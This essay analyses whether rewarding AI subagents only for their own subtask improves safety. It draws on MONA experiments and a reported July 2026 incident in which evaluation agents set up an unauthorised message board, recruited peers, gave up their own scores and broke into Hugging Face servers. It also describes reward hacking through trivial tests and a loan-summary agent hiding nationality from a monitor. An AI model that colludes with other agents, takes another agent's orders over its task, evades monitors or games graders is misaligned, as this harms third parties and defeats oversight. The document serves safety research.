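# Rewarding Subagents Only for Their Own Subtask: Is It a Worthwhile Safety Measure?

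## What it means to reward a subagent only for its own subtask

Language models now often work in teams. One running copy of a model, the *orchestrator*, splits a user's task into parts and gives each part to another running copy, a *subagent*, which does the work and reports back. The orchestrator then combines the reports into an answer. Each copy, or *instance*, has its own instructions and its own record of the work, though all of them may run on the same neural network. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work this way. When the company's collaboration tool is switched on, a model can launch a small number of subagents, delegate to them and exchange messages with them, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, a security breach in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems.

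According to *When to Use Subagents* (2026), subagents tend to help when the parts of a task have few dependencies on each other, and a single agent often does better when they have many. These dependencies also affect how much sense it makes to grade a part on its own. A grader can score a translation of chapter three without seeing chapter four, but it can judge little about half of an encryption protocol without seeing the other half.

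One proposed safety measure is for developers to reward each subagent during training only for how well it did its own part, and not for the success of the whole system. The hope is that training would then give a subagent no incentive to cheat, or to damage things everyone relies on, for the good of the team.

### Rewards for one instance and for a team

In reinforcement learning, an instance of a model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader gives the attempt a numerical score. The grader may be a test suite, another model or a person. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions from high-scoring attempts more likely and actions from low-scoring attempts less likely. Many current methods have the model attempt the same task several times and compare each attempt's score with the group's average, so an action becomes more likely when the attempts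 that contain it score above average.

The algorithm uses only the reward number, regardless of what produced it. OpenAI reports that in one of its own training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and was given a tool for comparing outputs against a hidden copy. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the hidden copy's environment, used the flaw to access the copy, and put the answer into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want is called *reward hacking*.

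A team complicates the scoring, since one final result may have come from twenty instances. Working out which of them deserve the credit or blame is the problem of *credit assignment*. The simplest answer is to skip it and give everyone the same number. That number is the *team reward*, R, which a grader computes from the final result. The opposite answer is the *role-bounded reward*, r, which depends only on the subagent's own subtask and comes from a *local grader* that looks at that subtask alone. Designers can also blend the two:

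reward = (1 − λ)r + λR

The mixing weight λ runs from 0, where only the subagent's own work counts, to 1, where only the team's result counts. OpenAI called a similar weight "team spirit" when it trained five agents to play the video game Dota 2 together. The safety proposal is to set λ to 0 for subagents. The orchestrator is responsible for the whole result, so its reward can still depend on R.

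Blends are common in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged a hand-picked pool of 84 methods, systems and reference works by the kind of reward each one uses. Fifteen combined several kinds, ten used a shared team reward, four rewarded each agent individually and three used rewards specific to a role. In every blend Zhang reviewed, the designers had set the weights by hand. Designers can adjust the mix, but they have little theory to guide them, even when performance is the only goal.

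Engineers have reasons besides safety to dislike a pure team reward. A subagent that contributed almost nothing to a successful run gets the same reinforcement as the one that solved the problem, and Zhang lists this free-riding among the recurrent failures of team training. A team reward can also discourage useful learning. Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* (2020) describes this difficulty from earlier multi-agent research. When one agent starts to learn a useful new skill, its clumsy first attempts get in the way of the others, so the shared reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying. Local rewards avoid both problems, at least where someone can write a decent local grader.

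The word "only" in the definition excludes any score that depends on other instances' work. Suppose the local grader for a patch installs the patch, runs the entire product and checks whether customers' orders go through. The score is assigned to one subagent, but it is a team reward because it depends on every other instance's work, and the subagent can raise it by interfering with that work. A properly role-bounded grader judges the patch against the subagent's own assignment and holds the rest of the system fixed.

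### Short-sighted over time, short-sighted across instances

*Myopic training*, an older idea in AI safety, also deliberately leaves something out of the reward. It restricts something different from subtask-only rewards, but the two are easy to confuse.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as the immediate one. Training favours actions that make the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … large, where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) set γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward reinforces an action. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, they add to that reward an overseer's judgement of how promising the action looks, made without seeing its outcome. They aim to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two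 steps are necessary to obtain an undeserved reward.

A role-bounded reward does not change the discount factor γ. A subagent that spends 300 steps on a database migration can still learn to take an action at step 5 for its effect at step 290, provided that effect raises its own score. It can even learn to hack its own grader over multiple steps. Its reward excludes the other instances' results, whenever they occur. An agent with γ at zero, by contrast, could be rewarded at every step for the whole team's current performance. It would ignore future rewards but still take the other agents' results into account. Neither restriction implies the other, but they overlap when subagents work in sequence, because most of the first subagent's effects on the second occur after the first has finished.

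The proposal here is the restriction across instances. It has no obvious founding paper and is best understood as a combination of older ideas. Farquhar and colleagues trace their own method to two sources. The first is Paul Christiano's 2014 idea of approval-directed agents, which were to act on an overseer's approval instead of on outcomes. The second is process-based supervision, in which a grader scores each step of a solution and not just the final answer. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. Most of the proposal is process-based supervision applied to subtasks instead of steps.

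Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the underlying difficulty earlier, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They imagine a house-building agent that creates a subsystem concerned only with stairs. The subsystem should care about stairs in the context of a house, or it will build a good staircase that leads into a wall. But if it has the whole goal of building a house, the agent has put a second house-builder inside itself and has not reduced the problem. They then ask how to get a subsystem to do its part rather than convince the wider system that it is doing so. Demski and Garrabrant were writing about goals in general, not a particular training method, but both worries apply directly to a subagent with a local grader.

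### The safety argument, step by step

Under a team reward, training reinforces a subagent's action if it raises the final score, even if it does nothing for the subagent's own subtask. The action might be warning another subagent about a bad assumption. It might equally be passing that subagent a stolen answer, or loosening a test that everyone's work has to pass. The training algorithm receives the same signal in each case, a higher R.

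This matters because final graders are far from perfect, so a subagent can raise the score without really helping. A team can also fool graders in ways a single instance can't. For example, one subagent can loosen a test while another writes code that passes only the loosened version. Neither step earns anything alone, but together they raise the score, and team reward reinforces both. This is multi-step reward hacking with the steps spread over several instances, so a monitor that reads one instance's record at a time would see only two slightly odd jobs.

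The habit may then carry over to other settings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the abstract of an Anthropic study, which found that models that learned to cheat on real coding environments went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious actors in other settings. Something similar may hold for collaboration. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents in training improvised ways to communicate with each other when the official collaboration tool was off, and it believes the behaviour began as generalisation from training with the tool on. An instance that has learned to serve the group might therefore serve a group that nobody set up.

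Under a role-bounded reward, when subagent A helps subagent B cheat, B's score rises but A's does not. The attempts in which A helps are therefore no more likely to beat A's average than the others, so training does not reinforce helping. If helping takes A time or clutters its patch, those attempts will tend to score below average, and training will make helping rarer.

This argument doesn't cover every kind of help. When helping doesn't lower A's reward, the role-bounded reward neither encourages nor discourages it, so the model keeps whatever tendency it already had. Trades can also survive. To illustrate the improvised channels, OpenAI made up a message in which an agent posts its answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. An agent that gets a usable answer back raises its own score, so a purely individual reward could reinforce the exchange. *Reward sacrifice*, where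 an instance lowers its own score to help others and gets nothing in return, is the behaviour that most clearly needs a team reward to explain it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that many safety properties of individual agents do not carry over to the group. A group can also have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. Ngo thought that a group whose members have different goals is probably less goal-directed than a single equally intelligent system, because the members pull in different directions. This favours giving each subagent its own reward. But he added that competition between members could push the group as a whole towards dangerous behaviour.

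### A patch and a shared test

An example shows where the mixing weight matters. An orchestrator has divided the repair of a payments program among several subagents, one of which has to fix a rounding error. A local grader scores that subagent's patch from 0 to 1. The team reward, also from 0 to 1, depends on how much of a shared test suite the finished program passes.

The subagent can write an honest patch, which the local grader scores at 0.8. The team gets only 0.5, because another subagent's module keeps failing a shared test. Or the subagent can write a patch that also weakens that test. The local grader scores this patch at 0.7 because the extra edit makes it messier, but the program now passes every test and the team gets 1.0.

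With mixing weight λ, the honest patch earns 0.8(1 − λ) + 0.5λ, which is 0.8 − 0.3λ. The shortcut earns 0.7(1 − λ) + 1.0λ, which is 0.7 + 0.3λ. The shortcut earns more when 0.6λ > 0.1, or λ > 1/6.

| Mixing weight λ | Honest patch | Shortcut | Shortcut that fools the local grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1/6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

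A sacrifice increases the subagent's total reward once λ exceeds a/(a + b), where a is what the subagent loses on its own score and b is what the team gains. Here a is 0.1 and b is 0.5. The threshold is low because the team gains five times what the subagent loses. That seems a natural pattern for tampering with shared resources, because one small edit changes the score of everything that depends on the resource. A developer who keeps a small team reward to encourage cooperation, say λ = 0.2, is already above the threshold of about 0.17 in this example.

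The last column shows a different failure. Suppose the local grader also runs the shared tests and, because of the weakened test, gives the shortcut 0.9 instead of 0.7. The shortcut then beats the honest patch at every λ, including 0, so restricting a subagent to its own score helps only as far as that score is sound.

The same numbers could also describe an honest second option, in which the subagent spends part of its effort telling the other subagent why its module fails. The score for the first subagent's own patch drops to 0.7, but the other module gets a real repair and the team scores 1.0. Because the scores are unchanged, any λ low enough to stop the subagent from weakening the test is also low enough to stop it from giving the warning, unless the local grader awards points for warnings.

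Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, after Bengt Holmström. An effort can benefit the group but leave the person who makes it worse off if their share of the result is too small. Malenfant (2026) built a text game around this problem in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each of two agents can answer a local question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and lose a further k to discover a hidden danger in the other agent's case and be able to post a warning. In the controlled version, scripted partners guarantee that the discovery leads to team success, worth 1.0 in total. If the agent receives a share α of that total, it gains more by looking for the danger only when α exceeds 0.35 + k. When k is 0.10, the agent therefore needs more than 45% of the team's reward.

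GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra, two of the five models Malenfant tested on this version, switched almost exactly at the formula's threshold. Nemotron looked for the danger in 0 of 405 decisions just below the point of indifference and in 404 of 405 just above it. Malenfant stated the payoffs in the game and did not train the models on them, so the result shows how closely some models follow a stated incentive. This is closely related to the effect of λ in training but does not measure it directly.

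### What the reward leaves out, the model may still know

A role-bounded reward changes only which actions training reinforces. The subagent may still have read the orchestrator's plan, know that five other instances are at work, and be able to predict that its patch will make the release fail. Farquhar and colleagues say of their own method that the agent may "know" how to carry out an undetectable hack but will not "choose" it, because at that moment it does not "care" about the later return (the quotation marks are theirs).

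They also acknowledge that myopic training removes the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies but does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent. If developers have succeeded in giving a model a character, it may pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. Ngo made a related point in another essay, *Multi-agent safety* (2020). He expected the most interesting behaviour of agents from rich multi-agent training to come from their dealings with each other and to be only loosely connected to the reward function. A motive that was useful throughout a long training, such as gathering resources or building coalitions, might then survive a short period of fine-tuning on something else. On that view, if a developer trains a model for months on team results and then switches the subagents to local rewards, the subagents may attend only to their own subtasks in tests but keep the motives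 they learned earlier.

Malenfant's game offers some evidence that models can understand an incentive without acting on it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered every question about which option earned more reward. But in decisions where looking for the danger lost them reward, Fable 5 still chose to look 97.9% of the time, and Opus 4.8 46.3%. In their visible reasoning, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Role-bounded subagents may therefore still warn each other, because models may bring that inclination with them from elsewhere. But the same inclination means that the reward alone may not keep subagents within their roles. A model that gives up its own reward to protect another instance from harm could, with a slightly different idea of harm, give it up to help that instance cheat.

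### Three questions for the evidence

The first question is what a role-bounded reward prevents. The patch example assumes that the shortcut earns more reward when the team is rewarded together, and that training would find it. We need evidence to tell whether real training has produced reward sacrifice of this kind, and how much of the cheating in teams would have increased each instance's own reward anyway.

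Rewarding subagents only for their own subtask also removes the incentive for acts that help only the rest of the team. Malenfant and Richards, in a 2026 paper on what they call hidden gifts, describe a simple grid world in which each agent earns a reward for unlocking its own door and the group earns a larger one if every door opens, but there is only one key. An agent has to put the key down after using it so that others can open their doors, and the reward for its own door gives it no reason to. Whether developers would accept the restriction will depend on how much real systems rely on such acts, and how far a careful local grader or a well-informed orchestrator can make up for their loss. Developers could avoid choosing between local and team rewards for subagents by training the orchestrator on the team's result while keeping the subagents *frozen*, with no updates to their weights.

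The boundary may not hold once a developer has drawn it. A local grader is another grader that a subagent could learn to fool. The definitions above also treat an orchestrator and its subagents as separate learners, but they are frequently one network with *shared weights*. If the team reward updates that network while it acts as the orchestrator, the same update changes the network that will act as the subagent next, regardless of the λ the developer chose for the subagent's role.

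## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the training suspected behind it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the *flag*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own isolated environment with its own score. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other.

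On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on its task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service, and it left a request for help where they could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.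 About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident matters here because some of these agents damaged their own chances of passing in order to help the others. This looks like reward sacrifice, but it isn't clear that the agents learned it from a team reward.

### Why the agents went to the board

The agents were trying to pass their tasks, and within hours of setting up the board they had a shortcut for working out any task's flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for information about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so any of them could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

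Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled only 25 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as interested in helping their peers. An agent could have more than one label, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

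Most of these agents had good reason to be stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason, and so more time to run out of legitimate ideas.

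The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents on the board are therefore an unusual sample, and the tens of thousands of others might not have acted the same way there.

### Agents that risked their own scores

To find out how the scorer and the test environment worked, agents ran what Wijk and colleagues call *self-risking experiments*, which could wreck the agent's own run. Some agents deliberately disabled the program they were supposed to attack, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If it didn't, they could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. Other agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers. By then they would have been shut down, so the information could help only the others, and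 a mistake could disrupt their own grading. In one early experiment, an agent promised to report back and never did. The others concluded that it had permanently crashed itself and warned against repeating the test.

One coordinating agent organised much of this. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and it appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One such agent, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its promise because the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote in its reasoning that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it concluded "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" and appears to have gone ahead.

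These agents often thought they were giving up very little. An agent that had seen its flag by an illegitimate route described itself as "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to disqualify it whatever it did next. The recruiter reminded KAM1196A that it was poisoned and had no score to lose. Another agent, with a very large budget left, worried that it would lose its chance of passing if it volunteered. Other agents urged it on, and it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

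The agents were actually giving up more than they believed, since a poisoned agent that simply submitted its flag would have passed. But they acted on their beliefs, so those beliefs are better evidence of what training had taught them. An agent that still valued its own score behaved differently. It was the first to propose sending back information about the scorer, and it had prepared an experiment of its own, but it removed the experiment minutes before submitting. It estimated that the risk was perhaps more than 20% and that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases.

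Some agents also helped when they had little left to gain. One that had already extracted the real flag from its own target used that flag to confirm to the others that the shortcut worked. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks and did not seem to free-ride on each other's work.

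Nobody knows how typical these cases are. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material and pick out examples. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

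### What is known about the training

The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about what happened between 26 June and 13 July, none of which covered training or the earlier message boards that agents had used during training in May. The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained the model, on intellectual property grounds. The investigators recorded one researcher's remark that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but they had no mandate to follow it up. Such training could explain why the agents took messages on the board as instructions.

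According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), four patterns contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to generalisation from training with its collaboration tool.

The communication typically started by accident. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, usually as a reminder to itself or to test how the system worked. Another agent would find the note, realise it was not alone and start using the same system to collaborate. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour. The research model's agents were also in training at a time when an unofficial message board was running, so the agents in the July incident may have practised using such a board, in addition to anything they carried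 over from the official tool.

OpenAI tried to measure the trend by reviewing the written reasoning from one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. These figures come from a single run and depend on what OpenAI's monitoring system recognised as communication.

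If those figures are right, training did not make the agents communicate more often, but it seems to have favoured exchanges in which one agent gave another something useful. An individual reward is enough to reinforce asking for help. On 12 May, for example, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Answering such a note is harder to explain, unless the agents were trading or the answering agent's reward depended on the asking agent's success.

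In its explanations of the incident, OpenAI does not say whether it based a subagent's reward on the subagent's own subtask, the final result or a mixture of the two. We can therefore only guess whether the reward depended on other agents' success. It would not be surprising if it did, since OpenAI used a partly shared reward for its Dota 2 agents and some published systems reward language-model subagents based on the final result.

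The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that public information shows only *subagent training*, in which a model learns to work under an orchestrator. The foundation interprets OpenAI as believing that this training played an important role in making agents defer to each other. But OpenAI has publicly attributed only the improvised communication to multi-agent training, and it lists the adoption of other agents' goals as a separate problem.

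### Three explanations for the sacrifices

At least three explanations fit some of the evidence, and all could be partly true. They lead to different predictions about when an agent would be willing to give up its own score, and about whether a role-bounded reward would have made any difference.

| Explanation | When an agent should give up its own score | Would a role-bounded reward have helped? |
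|---|---|---|
| A team reward taught sacrifice | When the group stands to gain more than the agent loses, even if nobody asks | Yes |
| Subagents learned to obey instructions they find in their environment | When another agent tells it to | No, and it could make things worse |
| Impossible tasks and ordinary reward hacking | When it thinks its own score is already lost | Very little |

**A team reward.** Suppose that n agents each have their own task, and that training rewards every one of them with the total number of tasks the group gets right. An agent has a probability p of passing its own task. By giving up that chance it can raise every other agent's probability of passing by q. The sacrifice increases its expected reward when

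(n − 1)q > p

If p = 0.2, q has to be more than 0.05 with five agents, but only more than about 0.0003 with 700. An agent that had learned this kind of trade in small teams would find almost any sacrifice worthwhile on a board with hundreds of members. The July evaluation had no such shared score, so the agents would have been repeating behavior that had previously been rewarded.

KAM1196A's reasoning about the "expected aggregate" looks a lot like this calculation. So do the first attempts to send back information about the scorer, which several agents made on their own initiative before the coordinator showed interest. A team reward would also explain why agents didn't free-ride.

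However, this explanation requires more than a team reward for subagents. Usually only the orchestrator submits an answer, so a subagent has no score of its own to lose. Training on the final result might teach such a subagent that it is expendable, for instance that it should test a risky idea and report the failure, but it would not give the subagent practice in trading its own score for another agent's. Agents would get that practice only if each had its own graded work and was also rewarded for the group's result. OpenAI has published nothing showing that it trained agents this way. If it did, a role-bounded reward would have directly removed the incentive to make that trade.

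**Obedience** is one possible explanation. A subagent gets its instructions from an orchestrator, usually as text in its environment. If following those instructions reliably leads to reward, a model can learn to follow them without working out the whole system's goal. A message board full of assignments, deadlines and owners would then resemble the settings in which the model learned to follow instructions. On this explanation, an agent gives up its score because another agent tells it to, and the size of the benefit hardly matters.

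There is a good deal of evidence for this. KAM1196A reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to the same coordinator. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. But obedience doesn't explain why some agents volunteered before anyone had recruited them. It also doesn't easily explain why others refused, including several that saw the attack discussed on the board and decided not to take part.

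A role-bounded reward would not fix this problem, because a local grader scores a subagent on whether it carried out its assignment, and that is the habit that went wrong. A team reward at least gives a subagent some reason to question a bad assignment, since complying hurts the final result. So if obedience was the main cause, rewarding subagents only for their own subtasks could have made the agents on the board easier to recruit.

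The third explanation is reward hacking on impossible tasks, which doesn't require training to have taught the agents anything special about teams. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found others doing the same, and pooled their work because each hoped to benefit. Most of those that volunteered for risky experiments expected to fail their tasks anyway.

This explains most of what is known about who came to the board and why. It fits the 93% figure, the interest in the scorer and the recruiters' preference for agents that were poisoned or nearly out of budget. It also fits the one agent that had something to lose and pulled out. It explains less well why a hopeless agent would help, since having nothing to lose isn't a motive for a sacrifice and the agent could just as well have stopped. But a mild inclination to be helpful would be enough when the agent gives up almost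 nothing by helping, and models can bring that inclination from elsewhere, as the Claude models did in Malenfant's text game.

A role-bounded reward would have helped little here, because each agent in July already had its own task and score and was trying to improve that score. The restriction could only have worked through earlier training, where an agent that cheated successfully on its own task would still have earned the reward.

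The third explanation probably covers most of the incident. The most convincing evidence for a team reward would be an agent that expected to pass, received no request, and gave up its pass for the others. No published case fits this description. KAM1196A and the agent with the large budget thought their scores were nearly worthless and were under pressure from recruiters. The early volunteers acted without being recruited, but they were close to the end of their budgets and risked failure without making it certain. The agent that had extracted the real flag gave up nothing by confirming the shortcut. Something beyond reward hacking seems to have made the agents so ready to help, but the published evidence can't show whether it was a team reward, obedience or general helpfulness.

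Researchers could separate them by putting the same model in a similar situation and independently varying whether its own task is solvable, how many other agents would benefit from a sacrifice, and whether another agent asks for one. OpenAI could also train otherwise identical models with different mixing weights, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Similar behaviour in Anthropic's agents

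Models from companies other than OpenAI have also coordinated without permission. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them.

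This shows that agents from a second company will look for partners in a test they are supposed to complete alone. It is weaker evidence that agents will make sacrifices for each other. An agent gives up almost nothing by leaving a message and some old accounts, and the institute does not report any agent giving up its own chances for another.

The institute's findings are also evidence that impossible tasks do not explain every transgression. In some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. In a number of other runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and the institute thinks near-impossible tasks do push models towards transgression.

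The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks that Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way to OpenAI, and argues that confirming this would help to show how readily such behaviour emerges from different kinds of training. The foundation would be less worried if subagent training turned out to be the main cause than if models had learned to recruit each other as a general strategy for solving hard problems, from training that has nothing to do with teams. In the second case, changing how subagents are rewarded would not remove the behaviour.

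### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes to training mostly address the second and third explanations. It is building some training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to stay within their original task and permissions even when they come across new tools, exposed passwords or persuasive peers. It is also relying more on graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In its technical report, OpenAI says it will also expand multi-agent training and testing so that agents can resist manipulation through unverified channels.

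None of these measures limits a subagent's reward to its own subtask. The new graders change what counts as good work by an individual agent, so they change the local reward r in the mixing formula but not λ. OpenAI may have changed λ without announcing it, or it may never have used a team reward for subagents. A week later it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. It reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Across a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. The overview does not mention the reward for subagents either.

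If a team reward did contribute to the incident, these remedies would leave part of the problem unsolved. A model that has learned to distrust strangers on a message board might still sacrifice its own work, or cheat, for a team that OpenAI has authorised. Teaching distrust also has risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that agents trained to resist exploitation by others may become more attached to their current goal, and so harder to correct.

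OpenAI also reduced break-ins without any retraining. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, instead of the lighter set-up it uses for testing research models. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The experiments measured break-ins and not sacrifice, so they don't show that the agents would have stopped helping each other. But a role-bounded reward still has to be weighed against much easier ways of preventing the damage.

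## MONA: experiments on cutting later outcomes out of the reward

The July incident can't show whether a narrower reward would have prevented anything. The closest controlled comparison comes from Google DeepMind. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues reported training some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others, on the same feedback, with the short-sighted method described earlier, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Google DeepMind (2025) described the work as the first to demonstrate safety benefits from short-term optimisation in language models.

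MONA restricts the reward over time rather than across instances. But in two of the three experiments, work passes from one step to the next much as it passes between subagents, so the results are also relevant to teams.

### The two objectives

Let sᵢ be the agent's situation at step i and aᵢ the action it takes there. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

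This is the discounted sum introduced earlier. The bracket contains the later rewards, and E averages them over the ways the task could go from here. Because the sum includes later rewards, agents can learn long plans, including plans to cheat.

MONA replaces the bracket with an overseer's opinion:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task, and rᴬ is the *approval reward*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a research team that spends weeks on the question. The overseer may read the agent's explanation of its plan but must not base approval on what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

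Farquhar and colleagues changed the training procedure only slightly. They recorded the language model's attempts as usual, split them into single steps, and ran the usual algorithm as if each step were a complete attempt.

How capable the agent becomes depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward a perfect agent could expect from that point on, MONA finds a perfect policy. If the approval equals the reward a human expert could expect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results are about measured reward, which may not be what the designers want.

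### What the agent has an incentive to influence

The main theorem uses diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward in its objective.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state and, through it, every later state until the task ends. Each state affects the reward for its step, and all those rewards count toward the objective. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from now on. Under MONA, the action still affects later states and rewards, but these don't affect anything in the objective, so the agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

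The approval has to stay on this list because it is part of what training maximises. An agent gains by making the overseer believe an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. But it gains nothing by using one step to weaken the overseer's judgement so that it can collect easy approval at later steps. The theorem therefore rules out an incentive to prepare for manipulation in advance, but not manipulation itself. It holds only if the diagram is accurate. If later results affect the approval in some way the designer has overlooked, the diagram is missing an arrow and the incentive returns.

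### Three experiments

In test-driven development, a programmer writes the tests for a program before writing the program. Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, do this for short Python problems. In the first step it wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the same model graded them on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. In the second step it wrote the program, and most of its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed.

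With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good, unseen tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but solved more of the real problems. It sometimes tried the same cheat, but training did not reinforce it.

In *43*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) pointed out to David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, that if the grader checks only correctness, trivial tests should score as well as thorough ones, so MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests. Lindner agreed that the grader probably had some bias towards more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions covered only correctness. The researchers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the reason to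 write trivial tests, but the grader's bias may partly explain why the agent wrote good ones.

The set-up was also artificial because the researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer. It was already good at such problems, and they wanted to leave room for improvement through training. They think this instruction subtly affected what the agent tried and learned.

In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

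The ordinary agent scored above that ceiling while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, and the agent's performance fell sharply. The same change did not affect the performance of the MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

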